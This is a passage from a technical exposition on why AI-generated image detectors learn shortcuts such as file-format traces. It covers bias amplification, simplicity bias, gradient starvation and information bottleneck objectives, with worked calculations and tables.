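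Subramonian and colleagues derived when such amplification should happen in a much simpler model, ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights. Each of their two groups has normally distributed features, its own true linear rule, and its own amount of noise in the labels. To study model size, they use a fixed random matrix to turn the d features into m new ones, then fit m weights. This is a neural network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and an untrained first layer. Their formulas for the error on each group are exact in the limit where m, d and the number of training examples n all go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed.

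The formulas predict amplification even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlation, and simulations closely match this prediction. When there are more features than examples, ADD peaks where the number of weights equals the number of examples. A model of this size can just barely fit every training label, including the noise, and makes very large errors on new data. A separate model has half the data, so it reaches this point at half the size, where EDD rises and ADD falls below 1. In very large models, ADD levels off above 1.

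The effect of the penalty depends on model size. With a strong penalty, ADD is close to 1 only because the penalty shrinks all the weights towards zero, so the joint and separate models make nearly the same poor predictions. As the penalty weakens, ADD generally rises above 1 in models with more weights than examples and falls below 1 in models with fewer. When the numbers of weights and examples are about equal, ADD first falls below 1 and then rises above it, so an intermediate penalty gives the least amplification.

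Training time should have a similar effect, because stopping gradient descent at time t approximates ridge regression with λ = 1/t. Subramonian and colleagues cite a result showing that the error after stopping early can be up to 1.69 times that of the matching ridge regression. Because the two methods are similar, an intermediate training time can also be best, although they report this pattern only for models with about as many weights as examples. They suggest searching for a penalty or stopping time that balances overall error against measured amplification.

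They also trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. In the training data, 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones were mislabelled. As training continued, the gap between networks trained separately on each colour grew much larger than the gap between colours in a network trained on both, as the theory predicted. Joint training can therefore reduce a bias as well as amplify it, since the joint network could learn the shapes of the green digits from the more reliably labelled red ones.

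The theory doesn't cover a forensic network that can rely on either a format trace or a generative cue. It concerns linear models and differences in error between groups, and its authors warn that nonlinear networks may amplify bias in other ways. They suggest that large models learn shortcuts as training continues, but their formulas for balanced groups don't include a shortcut.

### Simplicity bias

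Work on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones, deals more directly with competing cues. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible from that feature alone. If low values always mean one class and high values the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the feature, it needs six pieces.

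One experiment used images made by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs between test images did not change their output, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs alone would have allowed high accuracy, since one of the networks reached 95.4% when trained to tell cars from trucks without the digits.

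Networks can rely on an easy cue even when harder ones are more accurate. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which one feature gave 95% accuracy with a single cut, while each of the others gave 100% with six cuts. Without the easy feature, their networks learned the harder ones and classified the test data perfectly. With it, they reached only about 95% and ignored all the others, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings. These were small, fully connected networks trained on artificial data, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

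Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues extended the theory in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) and found that models trained on real photographs depended on only a few directions in the input. The bias isn't always so extreme. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks still use complex features when the simple ones are predictive only for some subgroups.

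The amount of training data also affects which cue a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule has a fixed cost, which is higher for rules that take more examples to learn, and a cost per example, which is higher for rules that predict the labels badly. With N examples,

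total cost = cost of the rule + N × average prediction loss.

Networks trained on little data learn the simple rule, but as the data grows, prediction matters more and they can switch to a complex but accurate rule. Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with two added cues, an easy-to-learn colour and a hard-to-learn set of watermarks. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed training set sizes at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976.

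More data helped when the digit's shape was harder to learn than the colour but predicted the label better. When the watermarks were the best predictor, more data eventually made the networks switch from the shape to the watermarks. A detector will therefore favour a format trace that is both easier to learn and more predictive than the generative cues, however many images it is trained on.

### Gradient starvation

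Gradient starvation is one explanation for why an easy cue can stop a network from learning others. In cross-entropy training, the size of an example's gradient at the network's output is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. Before training, a detector gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so every image has a gradient of about 0.5. Once the detector has learned the JPEG marks well enough to give the correct label a probability of 0.98, the gradient is 0.02, and the image contributes 1/25 as much to learning other cues, such as the sensor grain.

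*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and showed that features present in most examples of a class slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data and z₂ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

so that strengthening feature 1 weakens the response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and training couples them, meaning that learning one affects the gradients of the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model.

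The same paper illustrates the effect with two curved clusters of points. When a straight line couldn't separate them, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift made a straight line sufficient, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but penalising large outputs instead of large weights did. This supports the explanation, because the penalty stops the network from becoming very confident based on one cue.

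Gradient starvation is weaker when the easy cue sometimes fails. The detector still assigns a low probability to the correct label of images that contradict the cue, so the gradients from those images stay large. If every photograph in a dataset is a JPEG and every fake is a PNG, no image contradicts the file-format cue.

### A detector with two cues

A detector can come to depend on a shortcut even if training works perfectly. Suppose each image in a balanced training set has two cues, a format trace that agrees with the label 98% of the time and a generative cue that agrees 90% of the time. The cues are independent given the label, meaning that within each class, photographs or fakes, an error in one cue does not change the probability of an error in the other.

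The best way to combine such cues is to add each cue's log-odds if it points to "generated" and subtract them if it points to "authentic". A cue's log-odds are the natural logarithm of its probability of being right divided by its probability of being wrong, which is ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 for the format trace and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the generative cue. The trace outweighs the generative cue when they disagree, so the best classifier follows the trace on every image and is right 98% of the time.

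Suppose that, in use, each format trace appears in half of the photographs and half of the fakes, so the format no longer helps to tell them apart. The classifier's accuracy then falls to 50%, although the generative cue alone would still give 90%.

| Format trace | Generative cue | Share of training images | Classifier's score | Share generated in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Generated | 44.2% | 0.998 | 90% |
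| Generated | Authentic | 5.8% | 0.845 | 10% |
| Authentic | Generated | 5.8% | 0.155 | 90% |
| Authentic | Authentic | 44.2% | 0.002 | 10% |

The classifier's scores are exactly right for the training data but badly wrong in use. The generative cue still affects them, however, and the AUC in use is 0.70. If every image in use carried the trace associated with authentic images in training, accuracy would again be 50% at the usual threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.1 would restore it to 90%. This change would not help a network that had ignored the generative cue, which simplicity bias and gradient starvation might cause it to do.

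Like the cooking model, the classifier amplifies an association in the data, because the trace agrees with 98% of the training labels but with 100% of the predictions. Neither of the two formal measures detects this. B is 0 in training, and it is also 0 in use if half of the images carry each trace. To apply ADD, one could treat the 2% of images with a misleading trace as a group. The joint classifier gets all of them wrong and all the others right, but a separate classifier for each group would make no errors, because the one for the misleading group could learn to reverse the trace. EDD is then 0, so the ratio is undefined.

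If the trace agreed with the label less than 90% of the time, the best classifier would follow the generative cue instead. Two independent generative cues that each agreed with the label 90% of the time would have combined log-odds of 4.39, enough to outweigh the trace when both contradicted it. Real cues are seldom independent. JPEG compression, for example, adds block marks and removes grain at the same time. The generative cue also might not survive a compression penalty, which the next sections discuss.

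### Evidence from detectors

Research on detectors has documented biases but has not shown that training amplifies them. In the controlled test by Ricker and colleagues, compression perfectly predicted the label in the training data of the two biased detectors, so training could not strengthen the link between them. A test for amplification would have to vary how strongly compression predicts the label and compare that with how much the detectors rely on format.

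When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image encoder as a detector, the cross-entropy loss fell to about 0.2 within about 100 training steps, which they interpret as early shortcut learning. Adding a little random noise to the features slowed the fall and improved detection on unseen generators. These results fit the theory of simplicity bias, but a rapid fall in loss shows only that the training data contain some easy cue. That cue could come from the generation process itself, such as the upsampling pattern in GAN images, which even a linear classifier can detect.

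*Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "asymmetric bias learning" for two tendencies, classifying images by subject matter and relying on the patterns of the particular generators in the training set. Part of the evidence comes from t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional features as points in two dimensions. When CLIP features are plotted this way, images cluster by subject rather than by whether they are real. In the features learned by training on real and generated images, the fakes form a separate cluster for each generator.

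These maps show what information the features contain, but a detector doesn't have to use all of it. A classifier could put every generator's cluster on the correct side of its boundary and ignore the differences between the clusters. The clusters also don't show whether the detector is more biased than its training data.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP features of images from two GANs, then added images from a third and a fourth. Detection of GAN images improved, but detection of diffusion images dropped significantly. They attribute the drop to the classifier overfitting to the patterns and content of GAN images, and propose an adversarial training method to prevent this.

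The drop shows that more generators in the training set do not guarantee better transfer. Its cause is less certain, because each added GAN brought its own subjects and possibly its own file processing. If the detector relied more on marks that only GANs leave, it would have failed because the training set covered too few kinds of generator, not because of shortcut learning. Zhang and colleagues prove no theorem about asymmetric bias learning and do not measure how it develops during training, so it remains a plausible description of what they observed.

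## The information bottleneck as a training loss

The information bottleneck began as a theory of compression. Lossy compression usually requires someone to choose in advance which errors matter. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, avoided this choice by adding a second variable and treating information in the signal as relevant if it helps to predict that variable. In one of their examples, speech, a transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, so a recording can be compressed heavily without losing any of the words. For a detector, the second variable is the label.

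### The objective

A detector with a bottleneck has two parts. An encoder turns the image X into a latent code Z, and a classifier predicts the label Y from Z alone. Training should find the encoder that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X).

The first term rewards information about the label. The second penalises information about the image, called the rate, with weight β. If β is 0, there is no penalty, and a larger β means more compression. Tishby and colleagues put the multiplier on the other term and minimised I(Z;X) − β_T I(Z;Y), so their β_T is 1/β and a large β_T means little compression.

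The theory assumes that the encoder uses only the image, not the label, so p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) and the variables form a Markov chain, Y–X–Z. The code therefore can't contain more information about the label than the image does, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). It also can't contain more information about the label than about the image, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X). If β is above 1, the penalty for any information in the code is therefore larger than the reward, and the best code is the same for every image.

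A code Z is sufficient if it keeps all the information the image X contains about the label Y, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). An exact copy of the image is sufficient but doesn't compress anything. A minimal sufficient code has the lowest rate of all sufficient codes. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) proves that this code is p(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image. For a detector, this is a single number, the ideal score, and the code can drop anything that doesn't affect it.

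Suppose the only clue is sensor grain, which is as common in each class as in the dog example. The minimal sufficient code then records only whether an image has grain. Half of all images do, so the rate is 1 bit, but the code contains only 0.71 bits about the label. The other 0.29 bits carry no information about the label, because grain is an imperfect clue.

The trade-off curve shows the most label information that any code can carry at each rate. It starts at zero, rises less and less steeply, and becomes flat once the rate reaches that of the minimal sufficient code. The best code for a given β is at the point where the slope of the curve equals β. In the grain example, the slope starts at 0.81, so for any β above 0.81 the best code contains no information. For a smaller β, the best code is a noisy record of the grain that becomes more accurate as β falls.

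When the image determines the label with certainty, as in a training set where every photograph is a JPEG and every fake is a PNG, the curve is instead a straight line with slope 1 up to the entropy of the label (1 bit for balanced classes) and flat after that. In theory, every β between 0 and 1 then leads to the same best code, which contains only the label. The value of β still matters a great deal in practice, partly because networks are trained on an approximation of this objective.

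### Why images need an approximation

Tishby and colleagues assumed that p(x,y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels, is known. Their algorithm repeatedly updates a table of probabilities with an entry for every possible pair of input and code. This is feasible for inputs such as words, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so no computer could store the table for such images.

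Both terms of the objective have this problem. I(Z;Y) depends on p(y|z), the true probability of a label given a code, which requires an average over all images that could have produced the code. I(Z;X) depends on p(z), the distribution of codes over all possible images. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) mentions two exceptions, when the variables are all discrete and when they are jointly Gaussian, but neither applies to photographs encoded by a neural network.

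### Deriving the variational bottleneck

Alemi and colleagues replaced each unknown distribution with one that a network can compute, in such a way that the error always has the same sign. The derivation relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = E_p[ln p − ln q].

E_p is the average over samples from p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are identical.

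The first step deals with the label. By definition, I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[ln p(y|z)]. The classifier has its own estimate of the label's probability, q(y|z). Because the divergence of q from p can't be negative, the average of ln q(y|z) is at most the average of ln p(y|z), and so

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−ln q(y|z)].

The last term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and H(Y) is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. With two balanced classes, H(Y) is 0.69 nats, so a cross-entropy of 0.20 means the code contains at least 0.49 nats of information about the label on the same data. This bound is loose if the classifier is poor, because the code may contain information that the classifier doesn't use.

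The second step deals with the rate, I(Z;X) = E[ln p(z|x) − ln p(z)]. Here Alemi and colleagues replaced p(z) with a fixed distribution r(z), the prior, which in their experiments was a standard normal distribution in every dimension. The same argument now gives a bound from above:

I(Z;X) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

The right-hand side exceeds the true rate by exactly KL(p(z)‖r(z)), the mismatch between the prior and the actual distribution of codes.

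Together, the two bounds give a quantity that never exceeds the original objective. Reversing its sign and dropping H(Y) turns it into a loss to minimise:

loss = cross-entropy + β × E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

A developer therefore only has to add one penalty to the usual loss. Zhang and colleagues do this in EIB-Net, with β = 0.001. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* points out that the bound is exact only if the classifier outputs the true p(y|z) and the prior matches the true distribution of codes. Domb warns that a fixed prior adds an uncontrolled extra penalty, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement to compression alone.

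### What a latent dimension costs

The encoder doesn't output the code directly. For each dimension of the code it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the code is a random draw from the normal distribution they describe. Random draws are a problem for gradient descent, which needs to know how a small change in the network's weights would change the code. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing the draw as

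z = μ + σε,

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The noise no longer depends on the weights, so gradients can flow through μ and σ as they would through any other output.

With a standard normal prior, the KL divergence of one dimension has a simple formula:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

For a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has no penalty because it is pure noise. If the dimensions are independent, their penalties add up. The last column below shows the total for a code of 256 dimensions with equal penalties.

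| Mean | Standard deviation | Cost in nats | Cost in bits | Penalty for 256 dimensions at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.89 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 3.34 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.50 | 6.49 | 1.15 |

In the fourth row, the code uses 593 nats, so even a β of 0.001 adds 0.59 to the loss. A detector that guesses has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the penalty cancels most of the reduction in loss that even a perfect detector could achieve. The easiest way to lower the penalty is to let most dimensions become pure noise. If only one dimension keeps a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.002.

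The same β also penalizes rate only weakly. Lowering the cross-entropy by 0.01 offsets up to 10 extra nats of rate, although the label itself contains only 0.69 nats. The detector can therefore keep a great deal of irrelevant detail if it helps even slightly on the training set. The effect of β also depends on the code. Averaging the KL over 256 dimensions instead of summing it makes the penalty 256 times weaker.

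The penalty in the table is an upper bound on information, and it can be far above the true amount. If the encoder gave *every* image a mean of 2 and a deviation of 0.5, the dimension would carry no information about the image, but the penalty would still be 2.32 nats. Domb describes this extra penalty from a fixed prior.

### What Alemi and colleagues found

Alemi and colleagues first tested the loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a 256-dimensional code. At β = 0.001 the network misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose steeply once β exceeded about 0.01, where the rate fell below the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. But a network with a two-dimensional code still predicted well at β = 0.1, so a value of β that suits one network may be far too large for another.

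In their second test, Alemi and colleagues used a setup similar to a detector built on CLIP features. They trained a small network on the fixed features of a pretrained ImageNet classifier and varied β. The best accuracy was 80.12%, at β = 0.01, with a code of about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, the code held more than 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%. The unmodified classifier did slightly better than either, at 80.4%, which they attribute to insufficient training or poor settings. These results show that a network can discard nearly all of its information about an image and still classify it well, but they don't show that it discards shortcuts, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

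### Narrow layers and added noise

A narrow layer is a simpler constraint, but it limits the number of dimensions rather than the number of bits. A single 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, enough to give each image in a training set of 320,000 its own code. With unlimited precision, one dimension could hold infinitely many bits. Real networks are unlikely to use all this capacity, but nothing in the loss penalizes them for using it.

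Noise limits information as long as the signal can't grow. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the signal a standard deviation of S, one dimension can carry at most ½ ln(1 + S²) nats, which is 0.35 nats for S = 1. A network can raise this limit to 4.6 nats by scaling its features up a hundredfold, so fixed noise alone is easy to overcome. If the network can set the noise level itself, it can raise the limit even more easily by reducing the noise. When Alemi and colleagues reduced β towards 0, the learned noise shrank until the network was almost deterministic.

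The KL penalty discourages both responses. Its μ² term penalizes large means, and its −ln σ² term penalizes low noise, growing without limit as σ approaches 0. Because the penalty does not cap the information kept about each image, an encoder can use many bits for an image that is hard to classify and almost none for an easy one, whereas a narrow layer gives every image the same number of dimensions.

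### The conditional entropy bottleneck

The standard objective has an odd feature. Under the Markov assumption, the rate splits into two parts:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

The first part is information about the label, and the second is whatever else the code contains about the image. The objective rewards the first part through its label term and charges for it through the rate. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed charging only for the second part, by minimising

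I(Z;X|Y) − γ I(Z;Y).

He aims for a code that contains exactly the information needed to predict the label, so that I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Such a code exists when each image has only one possible label. It does not exist in the grain example, where I(Z;X) exceeds I(X;Y) by 0.29 bits even for the minimal sufficient code.

To make this trainable, Fischer replaced the single prior with a learned distribution for each class, b(z|y), which he calls the backward encoder. The penalty becomes KL(p(z|x)‖b(z|y)). Suppose an encoder places all photographs at a mean of −2 and all generated images at a mean of 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a standard normal prior, the penalty is 2.32 nats for every image. With one learned distribution per class, the penalty is 0, because the code reveals only the class. The backward encoder needs the label, but the detector uses this encoder only during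 training.

In *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Qin, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite this conflict as a reason for using a conditional bottleneck in their detector. They argue that the standard bottleneck can discard information that a detector should keep.

In the exact objectives, though, the conflict makes no difference to the result. Substituting the split of the rate into the standard objective gives

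(1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X|Y),

which has the same best code as Fischer's objective if γ = 1/β − 1. At β = 0.001, the double counting merely reduces the reward for each nat about the label from 1 to 0.999. The versions differ in practice because of their bounds: a fixed prior pulls both classes towards the same centre, and separate distributions don't.

The different positions of the multiplier make published values hard to compare. These are the equivalent settings for the exact objectives:

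| Version | Objective | Larger multiplier means | Equivalent of β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tishby and colleagues | minimise I(Z;X) − β_T I(Z;Y) | less compression | β_T = 1,000 |
| Alemi and colleagues | maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) | more compression | β = 0.001 |
| Fischer | minimise I(Z;X|Y) − γ I(Z;Y) | less compression | γ = 999 |

Qin and colleagues put β on the classification loss, so their values also run in the opposite direction from those of Alemi and colleagues.

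Fischer compared the two bottlenecks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, at seven settings equivalent to a β between 0.007 and 0.73. The conditional version was more accurate at every setting and better resisted attacks that alter the pixels slightly to cause a particular error. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, proved that either bound can be the tighter approximation of the original objective. Tightness therefore doesn't explain the advantage in general, although Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, describe the conditional version as tighter. Geiger and Fischer suggest that the conditional loss may be easier to optimise, or useful for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck theory. The standard version in Fischer's test had a learned prior, so a fixed prior can't explain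 the difference either.

Domb also found a small advantage for a conditional bottleneck on Fashion-MNIST, with a best accuracy of 91.4% against 90.7%. He ran each setting only once and used a different kind of code for each method, so this adds little evidence.

Another of Fischer's experiments shows more clearly that a bottleneck can prevent memorisation. He gave the clothing pictures random labels, so networks could only memorise the label of each picture. Ordinary networks began to do so after about 40 passes through the data. Networks trained with either bottleneck at a β above roughly 0.0025 had still learned nothing after 100 passes. EIB-Net's β of 0.001 is below that range, although the two networks are too different for a direct comparison.

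Memorising pictures one by one takes many bits, whereas a format shortcut takes very few. In the dog example, the conditional bottleneck's penalty is zero for a code that records only the JPEG block marks, because all the information in that code is about the training label. The penalty is 0.29 bits for a code that records only the sensor grain.

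## Which cue survives compression

Whether compression removes a feature depends on how that feature relates to the label in the training data. When the two are unrelated, a short proof shows that compression removes the feature.

### The invariance theorem

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved that lowering the rate squeezes nuisances out of a code. Let n be a nuisance, such as the direction the dog faces. They assume that n is independent of the label Y, that the code Z depends on n only through the image X, and that Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Then

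I(Z;n) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The left side of the inequality is the information the code carries about the nuisance. I(X;Y) is fixed by the data, so each bit by which training reduces the rate lowers the upper bound on nuisance information by one bit. The proof has four steps.

1. Everything the code contains about the label and the nuisance comes from the image, so I(Z;Y,n) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. The chain rule splits the left side into I(Z;n) + I(Z;Y|n), which gives I(Z;n) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|n).
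3. The label and the nuisance are independent, so H(Y|n) = H(Y) and I(Z;Y|n) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,n). Knowing n as well as Z can't increase the uncertainty about Y, so this is at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z), which is I(Z;Y).
4. The code is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and substituting this into step 2 gives the result.

Only step 3 uses independence, and only step 4 uses sufficiency. Stopping before step 4 gives a ceiling of I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) on the nuisance information in any code. This difference equals I(Z;X|Y), the quantity that Fischer's conditional bottleneck penalises, so compression can limit nuisances even if training doesn't reach a perfect code.

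Suppose the dog pictures contain only two features, sensor grain and the direction of the dog. A code that records both has a rate of 2 bits. Its ceiling on information about the direction is 2 − 0.71 = 1.29 bits, enough to record the direction completely. A code that records only the grain has a rate of 1 bit and a ceiling of 0.29 bits, but it contains no information about the direction. The ceiling is loose because grain is an imperfect clue. Achille and Soatto show that for some nuisance, the gap between the ceiling and the actual information is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the image is known. If the image determines the label, a sufficient code is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when its rate is as low as possible.

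They also illustrated the effect on photographs of faces. They trained a network to predict 40 attributes, penalising the information in its weights rather than in its code, and then trained a GAN to rebuild each face from the code. With a stronger penalty, the backgrounds and hairstyles in the rebuilt pictures became more random while the facial features stayed.

### Where the proof fails for a format trace

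The earlier training set has two cues, a format trace F that agrees with the label Y on 98% of images and a generative cue that agrees on 90%. Knowing F reduces the uncertainty about Y from 1 bit to 0.141 bits, so H(Y|F) is far from H(Y) and step 3 fails.

The inequality also fails. A code that records both cues is sufficient and has a rate of 1.518 bits, and the two cues together carry 0.907 bits about the label. If the theorem covered the trace, the code could contain at most 0.611 bits about it, but it contains the whole trace, which is 1 bit. Step 2 still holds, but it only gives a ceiling of 1.469 bits, which is more than the trace's 1 bit.

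Sufficiency requires the detector to keep the shortcut. Each of the four combinations of the two cues has a different ideal score, so a sufficient code must distinguish all four, which means the trace can be recovered from the code. Compression can remove the trace only by losing some information about the training label.

Achille and Soatto considered a looser definition, under which a nuisance is anything that adds no information about the label once the image is known. A format trace would qualify because it is part of the image. They rejected this definition because every variable, including the generative cue, would qualify when the image determines the label.

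They do hope that invariance will stop a classifier from overfitting to spurious correlations between nuisances and labels in the training set. Their nuisances are independent of the label in the population, so these correlations arise only by chance in sampling and fade as the dataset grows. But in GenImage, the correlation between JPEG and real photographs, and between PNG and fakes, comes from how the images were collected, so adding more images collected in the same way would not remove it.

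### Counting the two cues in bits

The exact objective, I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), shows which cue a detector would discard. A two-valued cue that is right with probability a in each of two balanced classes carries 1 − h(a) bits about the label, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). The format trace therefore carries 1 − 0.141 = 0.859 bits and the generative cue carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The two cues point the same way on 88.4% of images, which leaves 0.023 bits of uncertainty about the label. They conflict on the other 11.6%, which leaves 0.623 bits. The weighted average is 0.093 bits, so the cues together carry 0.907 of the label's 1 bit.

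Copying either cue into the code takes 1 bit of rate, because each points to "generated" half the time. Copying the other as well adds only h(0.884) = 0.518 bits, because the first already predicts it 88.4% of the time. The table compares the four codes that copy whole cues. Its last column assumes, as before, that each format is equally common among photographs and fakes when the detector is in use.

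| Code contains | Rate (bits) | Label information (bits) | Objective at β = 0.05 | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.9 | Best AUC in use with training scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Generative cue | 1 | 0.531 | 0.481 | 0.031 | −0.369 | 0.90 |
| Format trace | 1 | 0.859 | 0.809 | 0.359 | −0.041 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.518 | 0.907 | 0.831 | 0.148 | −0.459 | 0.70 |

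If the code already contains the trace, adding the generative cue raises the rate by 0.518 bits and the information about the label by 0.049 bits. This improves the objective only if β is below 0.049/0.518, or about 0.09. The trace alone is better than an empty code until β reaches 0.86. For any β between 0.09 and 0.86, the best of the four codes keeps the trace, which is the shortcut, and drops the generative cue.

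In that case, compression makes the detector worse. Without compression, the scores still depend a little on the generative cue, and a developer could recover that cue by retraining the final layer on images with balanced formats. Compression removes the cue from the code, so retraining the final layer can no longer recover it.

Real encoders can also record a cue with some noise, which changes the limits slightly. Adding a noisy copy of the generative cue to an exact copy of the trace improves the objective up to a β of about 0.12, and a noisy copy of the trace can remain in the code up to a β of at least 0.92. At β = 0.5, the iterative algorithm of Tishby and colleagues finds that the best code of any kind for this example is a single noisy bit, which matches the format trace on 99.9% of all images and on 99.5% of those where the cues conflict. Restricting the comparison to whole cues therefore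 changes little.

The bottleneck penalizes the bits in the code regardless of how much computation it takes to produce them, so β does not offset the preference for easily learned rules that Marty and colleagues describe.

### Changing the reliability of the trace

Which cue survives depends on which one better predicts the training label. Below, the generative cue agrees with the label on 90% of images, while the reliability of the trace varies. The codes again copy whole cues.

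| Trace agrees with training label | β at which the code keeps both cues | β at which it keeps only one | Surviving cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | only 0 | 0 to 1 | Format trace |
| 98% | below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.86 | Format trace |
| 95% | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.71 | Format trace |
| 80% | below 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.53 | Generative cue |
| 50% | only 0 | 0 to 0.53 | Generative cue |

In the bottom row the formats are balanced, so the trace is a true nuisance and the theorem applies to it. Encoding the trace uses 1 bit and adds no information about the label. Minimizing the same loss that preserved the shortcut therefore now removes it, and keeps the generative cue up to β = 0.53. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) accounts for this dependence on the data by defining robust features as the minimal sufficient code for an ideal distribution, one free of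 spurious factors. A bottleneck is instead optimized toward the minimal sufficient code for its training distribution, whether or not that distribution contains spurious factors.

The 80% row is the most encouraging for a bottleneck, because compression removes the trace even though it still carries 0.28 bits about the label. That row might describe a dataset whose developers matched formats carefully but imperfectly. The top row describes the original GenImage, where every positive β below 1 favours the trace alone.

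The β of 0.001 in EIB-Net is lower than every positive threshold in the table. With the exact objective, compression at that setting would neither remove the shortcut nor damage the generative cue in any of the middle rows. However, training minimises the variational bound, whose rate term can be far larger than the true rate, so these thresholds don't apply directly to a published β.

### When the code is just the label

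Another difficulty is that when the image determines the label, the smallest sufficient code is just the 1-bit label. In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) constructed a code that copies the label with probability α and otherwise outputs 0. As α goes from 0 to 1, this code traces the whole rising part of the trade-off curve. It is optimal at every point, yet it reveals nothing about the image beyond its label.

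Suppose that JPEG block marks and an upsampling pattern each perfectly separate real from fake images in a training set. One detector computes the label from the marks, and another computes it from the pattern. Both produce the same code for every training image, so they have the same cross-entropy and the same rate, and the bottleneck objective is equal for both at every β. The objective restricts what the code contains but not how the encoder computes it. On a fake saved as a JPEG, the first detector is wrong and the second may well be right.

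This can happen even when the cues are imperfect. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that each input usually occurs only once in a training set, so the input determines the label there, however noisy the cues are. A flexible enough encoder could reach the 1-bit code by following the format trace and memorising the exceptions. The calculation with two cues describes the population the images come from, where memorising exceptions is impossible. Kolchinsky and colleagues also prove that their results hold approximately when the input only nearly determines the label.

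Their experiment on handwritten digits used a two-dimensional code. Varying β produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed code, ten compact clusters, one for each digit, and a collapse into a single cluster. The collapse came at a β of about 0.45, although the theory puts it at 1. Squaring the rate in the penalty, so that the objective becomes I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)², produced intermediate amounts of compression, but the resulting clusters had no obvious meaning. In one run, eight digits were grouped together and 1 and 7 were left on their own, while other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

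A detector has only two classes, so it can't form such groups. On the rising part of the curve, I(Z;X) equals I(Z;Y), and every optimal code is a copy of the label with more or less noise. The squared penalty would give a developer finer control over the amount of noise but wouldn't affect the choice of cue. Kolchinsky and colleagues don't reject the bottleneck for classification, and they mention better generalisation and resistance to adversarial inputs as reasons to control compression.

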